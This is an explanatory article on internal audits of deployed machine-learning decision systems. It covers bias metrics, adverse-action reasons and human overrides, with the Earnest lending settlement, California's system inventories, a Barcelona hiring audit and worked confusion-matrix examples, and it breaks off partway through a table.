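# Internal audits of deployed machine-learning decision systems: checking bias, explanations and human override

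## What an internal audit of a decision system is, and why accuracy is not enough

In an internal audit of a machine-learning decision system, an organisation's own auditors check whether the system treats people as the law and the organisation's rules require. The decision system is the model together with the rules, staff and software that turn its output into a decision about a person, such as whether to offer them a loan, a job interview or a benefit. The organisation that makes the decisions is the deployer. A separate company, the vendor, may have built the model and may not disclose how it works. Auditors check the system's accuracy, which is the share of cases it decides correctly, but they also check whether it disadvantages a protected group (people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which the law forbids discrimination), whether rejected applicants get the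 true reasons, and whether human reviewers can actually influence decisions.

A case in Massachusetts involved all of these. On 10 July 2025, the state's Attorney General, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances private student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement document, her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the detailed allegations. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of state or federal law. It settled without admitting anything, and no court ruled on the facts.

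The first group of allegations concerns bias. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard, with variables and weights that people chose because they supposed these would predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average loan default rate associated with the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be denied loans or given worse terms, though the document does not include a figure for the gap. Earnest allegedly did not test its models, or the effect of particular inputs, for disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. It also designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce the refinancing decisions, so a fault in the old decisions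 could pass into the new model.

A US lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons. When Earnest's staff declined an application by hand, they picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational variables, such as school rank and degree type, that the models used and could lead to a denial. Staff who could not find the true reason picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, the application went to an employee, who had to work out why the credit model had declined it without being able to see how that model worked.

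The last group concerns overrides, decisions in which a human reviewer departs from the system's recommendation. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception. In practice, until 2018, underwriters (the staff who assess applications) could change approvals and interest rates at their own discretion, and Earnest did not routinely record when they did. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but gave no policy on how to balance them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that the score did not support. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes.

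The settlement comes close to ordering Earnest to carry out an internal audit. Earnest must test its models for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update. It must have a way to check each reason on every notice, put controls on overrides, and stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank. It has 180 days to review its own compliance, 90 more to correct what it finds, and 60 more to report to the Attorney General in writing, followed by annual reports for three years. Earnest may hire outsiders to help with the review but stays responsible for it.

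The Attorney General faulted Earnest for having no firm procedure to check that its chosen variables predicted default, but she did not allege that the models predicted badly.

### From a score to a decision

A credit model typically estimates the probability, p, that an applicant will repay. The lender then has to choose how high p must be to approve a loan. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender g and a default costs it l. The expected gain from lending is p × g and the expected loss is (1 − p) × l, so a lender that cares only about expected profit approves when p is greater than l / (g + l). If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the threshold is 0.8. A lender that wants to grow quickly might use the same model with a threshold of 0.7, which would also give loans to applicants whose p is between 0.7 and 0.8.

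Other steps come before and after the score. Earnest's process generally had three stages: a prescreen, a "quick decline" stage and a risk score. The first two included knockout rules, which reject applicants automatically. Until 30 June 2023, one of these rules rejected everyone who did not have at least a green card, before they had submitted a full application and without considering their ability to repay. For the remaining applicants, the score recommended approval or denial and an interest rate, and an underwriter could then change either. The risk model's accuracy therefore covers only part of the process. It leaves out applicants rejected by a knockout rule, and it describes the model's recommendations even where an underwriter decided otherwise.

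### What makes an audit internal

Cox (2026) defines internal auditing as "an independent, objective assurance and advisory service" in a publication for the Australian branch of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. Assurance means a statement, based on agreed criteria, that gives others more confidence in how an organisation runs and controls something. The auditors usually work for the organisation, so "independent" means only that they are independent of the people who build and run the system. *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, a guide by Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues published by the IIA's Spanish branch, recommends that auditors follow AI projects from the beginning, stay out of the implementation, and report deficiencies to the board and senior management.

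Auditors compare a criterion with a condition. The criterion is what should be happening, and may come from a statute, a policy or a contract. The condition is what the auditors observe is happening, and their evidence may be records, interviews or calculations they have rerun. A finding is a gap between the two. For instance, Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive a certification that any new underwriting factor complied with the fair lending policy, but according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the officer never received one. An auditor could have made that finding by asking to see the certificates, but detecting the alleged effect of the Cohort Default Rate requires comparing outcomes between groups.

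Internal audit is easily confused with model validation, a separate function in banks that also checks models. Validators examine whether the data represent the people the model will score, whether the model has merely memorised its training data, and whether its estimates are stable. *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* (De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues, 2025) places validation at the second level of control and internal audit at the third. The first level is the business itself. An auditor may therefore examine the model, the validators' work and how staff use the model in granting credit. De Palma and colleagues, all at the Italian bank UniCredit, add that validators have so far concentrated on the models that regulators oblige banks to validate, and that other machine-learning credit models get less attention at the second level, which leaves more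 for audit to do. This account comes from auditors, who would fill the gap they describe, but it gives a practical reason to ask early on who, if anyone, has validated the model.

External auditors have less reason to protect the organisation, but they also have less access. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that outsiders can often see only a model's outputs, because companies protect the training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Internal auditors can read the code, the policies and the emails. However, they share an interest with the organisation they are auditing, and Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, warn that an audit can become an exercise in managing the organisation's reputation. In the Earnest case, an outsider who sent in test applications might have detected different treatment of different colleges,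 but could hardly have learned of the missing certificates or of the internal messages in which staff discussed individual underwriters' biases. The Attorney General learned of them through an official investigation.

### The stages of an audit

Raji and colleagues divide an internal audit into five stages, abbreviated SMACTR: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They designed the process for products that have not yet launched and illustrated it with two invented examples: a child-abuse screening tool and a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile.

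In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and how seriously, and which principles they will judge it by. They do little work on the system itself during this stage. In mapping, they find out who built each part and how the parts fit together, and interview the people involved. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the child-abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, while a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

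In artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents that should exist and note which are missing. Two are particularly important: the model card, which records a model's intended use and how it performs for different groups, and the datasheet, which records where the data came from. The auditors may make the product team write any missing documents, or write them themselves. In testing, they feed the system inputs that they expect to provoke the listed failures, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In reflection, they compare the results with the expectations from scoping and agree a repair plan with the engineers. They may also advise the organisation to drop the product. A file of all the documents lets someone later reconstruct why the team made its decisions.

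Once a system is in use, an audit can no longer prevent its launch, but the auditors can examine real decisions, the notices sent to applicants, and whatever record staff kept of their overrides. The audit criteria also change, because a lender with live customers has to comply with statutes. Raji and colleagues mostly measure a product against the organisation's own declared principles, which they acknowledge critics find vague.

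De Palma and colleagues object that frameworks of this kind are too high-level and lack detailed steps for auditing an algorithm. They organise their own audit around the life cycle of a credit model. The objection is largely fair, since Raji and colleagues ask how similar a model's performance must be across groups before an auditor can accept it, but leave the answer to future standards. They do offer an order of work, in which the auditors decide what would count as a failure before they see any results.

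Professional guidance from 2025 and 2026 adds some detail, mostly on governance. The Spanish guide by Tortosa Illana and colleagues has the most concrete programme, covering six areas: governance, data architecture, data quality, performance, "black box" models whose workings are hard to explain, and human factors and bias. In its best tests, auditors run the model themselves instead of reading about it. They independently repeat a randomly chosen past run and compare the outputs, or feed the model abnormal data to see how it reacts. The guide is less detailed on bias. Auditors are to obtain the history of bias reviews and judge whether the corrections were suitable, but the guide gives no measure of the difference between groups, although it gives several of predictive performance.

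The accountancy body ICAEW goes further in the same direction in *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026). It holds that most AI risk lies in governance, accountability and human oversight rather than in code, and that the Global Internal Audit Standards do not require auditors to validate models technically. Chandnani's *Adult Supervision* (2026) likewise urges auditors to focus more on people than on algorithms, though its four pillars for assurance include bias control and explainability. For overrides, this advice fits the Earnest allegations well. Earnest had a written policy on exceptions that would have satisfied an auditor who only read it, whereas ICAEW tells auditors to test what staff do day to day. The advice is not enough for bias, which has to be measured. If neither the developers nor the validators have measured it, the auditors must do so themselves or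 report that nobody has.

The profession also does not require its members to cover any of this in a set way. The IIA issues Topical Requirements, which set mandatory minimum coverage for audits of certain risks, but none covers AI. *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard* (Seeuws and Stroebel Powers, 2025) explains that this is because people do not yet agree on how organisations should govern and control AI. The IIA's *Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement*, issued in April 2026, dealt with another subject. The IIA does offer voluntary aids for AI, such as the questionnaires for boards, managers and audit committees in its *AI Framework Support Tools*.

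### Equal accuracy, unequal treatment

The running example from here on is an invented lender with 10,000 applicants in two groups. Group A has 6,000 applicants, of whom 4,800 would repay a loan. The lender approves 4,500 of the 6,000, and 4,050 of those approved repay. Group B has 4,000 applicants, of whom 2,400 would repay. The lender approves 2,000 of the 4,000, and 1,800 of those approved repay.

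| | Would repay, approved (right) | Would repay, refused (wrong) | Would not repay, approved (wrong) | Would not repay, refused (right) | All applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 4,050 | 750 | 450 | 750 | 6,000 |
| Group B | 1,800 | 600 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Both | 5,850 | 1,350 | 650 | 2,150 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. A real lender could not fill in the columns for refused applicants, because it never finds out whether they would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, which we set aside in this example for now.

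The lender decides correctly for 4,050 + 750 = 4,800 of the 6,000 people in group A, which is 80%. In group B it decides correctly for 1,800 + 1,400 = 3,200 of 4,000, also 80%. A report of accuracy by group would show no difference, even though the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 75% in group A and 50% in group B.

Accuracy misses this because it counts two kinds of mistake together, although they harm different people. Refusing someone who would have repaid harms the applicant. Approving someone who then defaults costs the lender money and may harm the borrower too. The lender wrongly refuses 750 people and wrongly approves 450 in group A, and wrongly refuses 600 and wrongly approves 200 in group B. Accuracy would be the same for any other split with the same total. If G people in a group would repay and the lender makes E mistakes, the number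 it approves can range from G − E, when every mistake is a wrongful refusal, to G + E, when every mistake is a wrongful approval. Group B has 2,400 good payers and 800 mistakes, so the lender could approve anywhere from 1,600 to 3,200 people, a selection rate of 40% to 80%, with the same 80% accuracy.

Accuracy is not a good guide to the lender's own interests either. If the lender approved every applicant in group A, it would be right about the 4,800 who repay and wrong about the 1,200 who default. Accuracy would still be 80%, but defaults in that group would rise from 450 to 1,200.

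The gap in selection rates does not prove that the lender treats group B unfairly. In group A 80% would repay, compared with 60% in group B, so even a lender with perfect foresight would approve the groups at rates 20 percentage points apart, instead of 25. Whether the gap counts as a fault depends on which measure of bias the auditor adopts, and the measures conflict. The auditor still has to ask, and the accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the gap. The table would also look the same if the lender had sent a false reason to all 3,500 refused applicants, and it does not show whether staff accepted every one of the model's recommendations or reversed hundreds of them.

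### What the law requires, and from when

Several laws require parts of such an audit, but none of the four described here requires all of it. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The employer's own staff do not qualify as independent. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring and recruitment systems as high-risk and sets duties on data governance, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, notes that the Act does not make internal audit mandatory. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems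 embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). In the UK, data protection rules in force since February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 require a deployer that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement to tell the person, and to let them contest it and obtain human intervention. The oldest of the four laws is the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination in lending. Amendments of 1976 added the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal, on which Massachusetts relied against Earnest. Federal backing for tests of unequal outcomes is less secure, because the Consumer Financial Protection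 Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Act.

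## Setting the scope: the whole decision process, its records and its vendor

Auditors can examine only the systems they know about, so they begin with an inventory of every system that helps to make decisions about people. A questionnaire is a poor way to compile one, and California's first attempt is an example. A 2023 state law requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (California Department of Technology, 2025) describes the first round, in which the department emailed 204 state agencies and gave them the legal definition. It received 198 replies, none of which reported a high-risk system. Yet the news site CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California was using algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend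 and had used them to stop unemployment benefits.

The second round produced a longer list. The California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies, held follow-up interviews and listed six high-risk systems in use, according to its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). The state's prisons had used one of them, an assessment tool called COMPAS, for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The department credits its closer questioning for the increase, but it describes interviewing agencies that had already reported something. Such interviews can remove wrong entries but will not find a system at an agency that reported none. Six agencies did withdraw seven systems. One of them withdrew its video-surveillance software after its managers confirmed that the automated features were off, but an auditor would check the settings.

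### Software that nobody calls AI

Several of the six California systems are products that an agency bought, including a Thomson Reuters tool that rates unemployment claims for fraud risk and a Turnitin tool that flags student essays as possibly AI-written. Another includes a parole form with a built-in scoring formula. The formula combines ratings of a person's housing, employment and other circumstances with two risk scores, and recommends either discharging the person or keeping them on parole. Staff who fill in the form may well not think of it as an automated system.

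Spreadsheets are even easier to miss. In a draft rule, California's privacy regulator cited the use of spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss as an example of automated decision-making (CPPA, 2024). The final rules exempt spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making, according to National Law Review. Businesses already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. A spreadsheet whose ranking a manager approves may fall outside these rules, but an auditor should still list it, because the auditor has to find out whether the manager evaluates the ranking before approving it.

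An auditor is likely to miss less by starting from the decisions instead of the software. The auditor lists every kind of decision the organisation makes about individuals, sits with the staff who make them, and writes down each form, file and score they use. Purchase records and the IT department's list of installed software provide a cross-check.

The auditor then ranks the systems by the harm a wrong decision does, which depends on how badly it hurts someone, how many people it affects and how easily they can get it reversed. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to that harm. The parole formula is simple arithmetic, but it belongs far above the tool that California's cannabis regulator is developing, which uses an OpenAI model to judge whether packaging appeals to children. A mistake in the formula can keep someone on parole, while a cannabis business can email the regulator and ask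 staff to look again. A system can also rank higher because it affects many people. In the last week of 2020, a fraud-detection system paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 Californians, KPBS reports.

### Mapping one decision process

For each system near the top of the list, the auditor traces how a case moves from application to appeal. Few existing measures are that broad. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

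The invented lender from the previous section shows why the route matters. Suppose the lender first rejects anyone with a short credit history, then scores the rest, applies a threshold, and lets staff change the result. Each percentage in the table below is a share of the row above it. The last column is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

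| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 6,000 | 4,000 | |
| Passed the filter | 5,700 (95%) | 3,200 (80%) | 0.84 |
| Scored above the threshold | 4,560 (80%) | 2,080 (65%) | 0.81 |
| Approved after staff review | 4,500 (98.7%) | 2,000 (96.2%) | 0.97 |
| Whole process | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |

Multiplying the unrounded ratios for the three steps gives the ratio for the whole process, 0.67. A US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The whole process is well below that threshold, even though every step is above it. An auditor who tested only the model would find a ratio of 0.81 and might not examine the rest of the process.

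The row for staff review also shows only the net change. In group B, staff might have refused 120 people whom the model recommended and approved 40 whom it did not. The total would fall by only 80, although staff overrode the model 160 times. To see the individual overrides, the auditor needs a decision log with an entry for every case, including those that a filter rejected before the model scored them.

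| Step | What the log should contain | What the auditor cannot check without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | Applicant, time, and the inputs as they stood that day | Whether the system used correct information, and who applied in the first place |
| Filters | Each rule and its result | How many refusals came from rules instead of the model |
| Score | Model version and score | Whether a rerun gives the same score, and whether a gap began with an update |
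| Threshold | Threshold in force and the resulting recommendation | Whether everyone faced the same threshold |
| Human review | Reviewer, and the times they opened and closed the case | Who departs from the recommendation, and after how long a look |
| Final decision | Decision, reason and time | Whether the reason given to the applicant is the real one |
| Appeal | Grounds, result and time | Whether the organisation corrects its mistakes, and for whom |

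Ordinary business software often fails to keep these records because it stores only the current state of a case. If an applicant's income changes in the database after the decision, a rerun will use the wrong figure. If a reviewer's decision overwrites the recommendation, there is no record of the override, which auditors need for later tests of reviewers. California's parole system records overrides more carefully than Earnest, the student lender, allegedly did. An agent who departs from the recommended response to a parole violation must identify the factors that justify it, and the department monitors a report of these departures.

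Appeals may take place outside the organisation. California's prison service uses a score from 1 to 5, calculated from criminal records, and people who score 5 cannot enter its community re-entry programmes. The service cannot change an automated score. Anyone who disputes one has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history, so an auditor who reads only the prison service's files will learn little about how often the scores are wrong.

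### Barcelona: an audit with most of the log missing

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports on an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which puts forward registered job seekers for employers' vacancies. The auditors came from an outside firm, Eticas, but the agency cooperated and they worked with its operational data, about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. The process has seven stages, and each lacks records the auditors needed.

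1. An employer submits a vacancy. The agency has no documented procedure for checking whether the requirements are discriminatory.
2. One analyst takes the vacancy. Nobody can compare that analyst's decisions with a colleague's.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms, which nobody records.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a platform the agency buys from a vendor. Its filters include sex and age, and the agency does not record which filters analysts use. The vendor disclosed neither its matching and ranking logic nor any fairness tests of its own.
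5. The platform returns the matching profiles. There is no record of the people it left out.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist, without written criteria or reasons.
7. The employer interviews and decides. The agency does not systematically collect the results.

Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But hiring is one of the worst-documented stages, because the agency does not systematically learn whom employers hire. Outcomes looked less equal when the auditors examined shortlisting and separated the jobs by salary and hours.

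| Jobs | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did about as well as men for low-paid and part-time work, and worse for the rest. The salary figures should be read with some caution because the three bands must leave out a good many entries. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, which is higher than their rate in any of the bands.

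Agency staff also matched women to lower-paid vacancies, with an average minimum salary of €16,492 against €17,639 for men. The gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so the mix of sectors does not explain all of it. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the shortlisting rate was 10.4% for women and 13.3% for men. People over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the data. The service may exclude them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. Candidates recorded as non-binary or other had a shortlisting rate of 3.51%, but there were only 285 such entries, and Galdón-Clavell treats the result as indicative.

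The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, and no documented intervention explains the change. Over the same period, shortlisting rates fell for both sexes, from about 18% to about 9%. Halving both rates would alone have halved the gap, to a little over 3 points, so something else also changed, perhaps the analysts' behaviour or the mix of candidates and vacancies. An audit in only one of those years would have given a misleading picture of the other, which is one reason to repeat the measurements.

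The data could not establish what caused any of these disparities. The possible causes are who registers, how TalentClue filters and how analysts choose. Separating them would require at least the candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, which the dataset lacks, as well as the search terms, the filters and the list of people left out. Gender was also missing from 24% of entries and country of origin from 14.5%. Galdón-Clavell argues that the full-time gap cannot reflect candidates' preferences, because analysts do the matching. That seems too strong, since analysts search profiles that candidates supply, and Galdón-Clavell acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that applicants' characteristics may contribute.

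The paper also presents the case as proof of what model-only audits miss, but the equal hiring figures measure the outcome of the whole process, not the model alone. Nobody outside the vendor could test the matching by itself, so nobody knows what such a test would have found. The results do support the narrower conclusion that overall totals can look equal while the shortlists for better jobs do not. They also show why logs matter. If the deployer had kept a record of analysts' filter settings, someone could have checked in an afternoon how often analysts filtered by sex.

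### What kind of data the auditor needs

An internal auditor can usually get the organisation's own records, but a vendor may offer less, such as summary tables or a small sample, and a privacy officer may want to alter the data first. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how such restrictions affect an audit. They trained models on two real datasets, one about reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and the other about public health insurance among 221,702 people in New York. They then measured the gap between racial groups before and after degrading the data. They focused on outside auditors, but a deployer that cannot inspect its vendor's model is in much the same position.

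They compared three kinds of access. Summary tables give the auditor only counts of right and wrong decisions for each group. These can be enough to detect a problem. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relied on such tables when it investigated the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits. Data holders can also protect privacy by adding random noise to the counts, which rarely misled the simulated auditors unless the sample was small or the noise very heavy. But auditors can compare only the groups someone has already tabulated. A table of Barcelona's hires by sex would have hidden the full-time gap.

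Individual records that include the model's outputs are much more useful, provided there are enough of them. In the parole data, where the true gap was about 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did 25% of samples of 500. Missing values matter too. When the researchers deleted 1% of the values of the five most important inputs, for the disadvantaged group only, more than a quarter of the estimates fell outside the range that complete data gave, though an auditor might still have drawn the right conclusion.

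Removing inputs from the records doesn't distort the measured gap if the file contains the model's original outputs. If auditors have to run the incomplete records through the model themselves, the measurement suffers, and large gaps tend to look smaller than they are. This is a strong reason to log every score when the model produces it. If auditors have neither the outputs nor access to the model, they can try to train a copy, but they need to know the original model's type and settings and have considerably more data.

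Synthetic data, meaning artificial records generated to resemble real ones, did worst. Whenever there was a real gap, the synthetic records understated it, and records from one of the four generators made the groups look equal whether or not they were. The researchers had created their large gaps by reassigning people between groups, so the size of these errors may not carry over to a real lender. Even so, an auditor can conclude very little from finding no disparity in synthetic data.

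### What to secure from the vendor

A deployer has the most power to negotiate a vendor's participation in audits before it signs the contract. Vendors seldom take part otherwise. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 works on audits that go beyond the model, and only about a quarter discussed involving vendors. In one of those works, an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, the auditors were limited in what they could examine because the company depended on outside suppliers for models and training data.

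The most detailed template is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a non-binding working document for public bodies that a private deployer could adapt. Under these clauses, the system must record events automatically, and the supplier keeps the logs under its control and hands them over when the contract ends. The system's documentation must let the buyer or a third party assess compliance, and must cover accuracy for particular groups of people. The buyer may audit once a year, and again after any substantial modification. It can send an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. A supplier that does not fix defects in time is in default. The buyer pays for the audit and compensates the supplier for reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals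 a breach.

The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, considers the 2025 version a minor update with little guidance on putting the clauses into practice. An auditor would also notice gaps. Real-time access to logs is optional, and so is the duty to help explain individual decisions, which is where the clauses mention source code and model parameters. The clauses define a "substantial" modification as one that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose, which the supplier is best placed to judge. A smaller update could still shift scores for one group, so the deployer should ask for notice of every new version and a version number on every score. The supplier must test the system in the buyer's own environment on request, but the clauses don't expressly give the buyer the right to run its own test cases on the live system,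 which an auditor will want in writing.

The audit clause also limits audits to whether the supplier meets its contractual obligations. The template leaves the required accuracy levels blank for the parties to fill in, and it sets no limit on differences between groups. If the deployer does not specify what it will measure and what result it will accept, its auditors may get full access and still have no breach to report.

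## Bias metrics: what each one measures and why they conflict

Most bias metrics are ratios between cells of a confusion matrix, so an auditor can compute them from a few counts. Here are the counts for the invented lender. Good payers are applicants who would repay and defaulters are those who would not, whether or not they got the loan.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
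| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 4,500 ÷ 6,000 = 75% | 2,000 ÷ 4,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | approved good payers ÷ all good payers | 4,050 ÷ 4,800 = 84.4% | 1,800 ÷ 2,400 = 75% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 450 ÷ 1,200 = 37.5% | 200 ÷ 1,600 = 12.5% |
| Precision | approved good payers ÷ everyone approved | 4,050 ÷ 4,500 = 90% | 1,800 ÷ 2,000 = 90% |
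| Good payers among the refused | refused good payers ÷ everyone refused | 750 ÷ 1,500 = 50% | 600 ÷ 2,000 = 30% |

Group B's selection rate divided by group A's gives an impact ratio of 0.667, so the lender approves group B less often. Good payers in group B are also less likely to get a loan than good payers in group A. Precision is the same for both groups. The last row is worse for group A, because half of the group A applicants the lender rejects would have repaid, a larger share than in group B. An auditor who reported only one row could describe this lender as biased against group B, unbiased, or too strict with group A.

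### Whose complaint each metric answers

A regulator who suspects that a lender is excluding a group will usually start by comparing selection rates. If they are equal, the lender satisfies demographic parity, or statistical parity: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B), where P(approved | A) is the share of people in group A who are approved. This is the easiest metric to compute because it doesn't require knowing who would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other at equal rates. It can also rule out correct decisions. If this lender approved exactly the applicants who would repay, its impact ratio would be only 0.75, and parity requires a ratio of 1.

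Applicants who would have repaid but were refused have the strongest grievance. The system refuses 15.6% of good payers in group A and 25% in group B. Hardt and colleagues therefore propose equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates: P(approved | repays, A) = P(approved | repays, B). Their stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates. A perfect predictor would satisfy both. In lending, it is hard to say who is wronged by unequal false positive rates. A defaulter in group B could object that defaulters in group A were three times as likely to be approved, but it is doubtful that a loan helps someone who cannot repay it.

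The lender mainly wants to know whether the people it approves will repay. Predictive parity requires precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, to be equal across groups, so that P(repays | approved, A) = P(repays | approved, B). Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores instead of decisions, and requires that among people who score s, a share s of each group repays. Underwriters need this because otherwise a score of 0.8 could mean a different repayment rate in each group. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can still produce unequal precision. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, everyone approved in group A scores 0.95, and everyone approved in group B scores 0.85. If the scores are calibrated, precision is 95% in group A and 85% in group B.

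### Comparing like with like

A gap between whole groups may come from differences that the lender is entitled to consider. An auditor can check by comparing selection rates within strata of a legitimate factor L. Conditional statistical parity holds if the rates are equal in every stratum: P(approved | L = l, A) = P(approved | L = l, B) for every value l. Suppose the lender's applicants divide by income like this.

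| | Group A applicants | Group A approved | Group B applicants | Group B approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher income | 4,800 | 4,080 (85%) | 1,200 | 1,020 (85%) |
| Lower income | 1,200 | 420 (35%) | 2,800 | 980 (35%) |
| All | 6,000 | 4,500 (75%) | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) |

The gap between the groups disappears within each income band. This clears the lender only if income is a legitimate factor in the decision. If employers underpay people in group B, comparing applicants within income bands accepts the effects of that discrimination. Comparing within strata can also reveal bias that overall rates hide. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the overall rates.

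Individual fairness compares individuals rather than groups. Hardt and colleagues recount that Dwork and others proposed giving similar people similar chances. For two applicants x and x′, the difference between their chances of approval must be no larger than d(x, x′), a number for how different they are in ways that matter to the decision. The difficulty is choosing d. For example, two applicants may have the same income and debts but degrees from colleges of different rank. Earnest, the student lender, used school rank in its models and would presumably have counted them as different.

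Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, requires that a person would have got the same decision had they belonged to the other group. Group membership may have affected the person's schooling, income and address, so the auditor needs a causal model of how these would have differed. In a simpler version of the test, the auditor changes only the group label in the record and reruns the system. A model that never receives the label will always pass this version, even if it uses postcodes as a stand-in for race.

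Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, showed how much a causal measure of bias depends on the assumed causal model. They generated 10,000 artificial credit applicants and built different causes of inequality into the data. In one version, sex affected approval only through debt and credit scores, which they had classed as acceptable routes. The model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, so the parity metrics showed a gap. Their own measure, the share of decisions that would change if sex had an effect only through forbidden routes, was zero. In a version with direct discrimination, it rose to 43%, but when they left the direct link out of their causal diagram, it fell to 1.2% and missed the discrimination. They knew the true diagram because they had generated the data, but an auditor of a real lender would have to argue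 for one.

### Why the metrics conflict

The lender's combination of equal precision and unequal error rates is not a quirk of the invented numbers. Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p would repay. The lender rightly approves TPR × p × N people and wrongly approves FPR × (1 − p) × N. Precision is the rightful approvals divided by all approvals, so the ratio of wrongful to rightful approvals is (1 − precision) / precision:

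FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − precision) / precision

Rearranging gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

For group A this is 0.8/0.2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.844 = 0.375, and for group B it is 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75 = 0.125. Both values match the table. If precision stays at 90% in both groups and the lender also makes the true positive rates equal, only p / (1 − p) still differs on the right-hand side. It is 4 for group A and 1.5 for group B, so group A's false positive rate must be 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7, times group B's. The only useful exception is a precision of 100%, which makes both false positive rates zero.

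An auditor can use the same arithmetic to work out how each kind of equality would affect lending if the lender kept its decisions for group A and changed only those for group B.

| Target for group B | Approved | Of whom default | Precision | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 2,000 | 200 | 90% | 0.67 |
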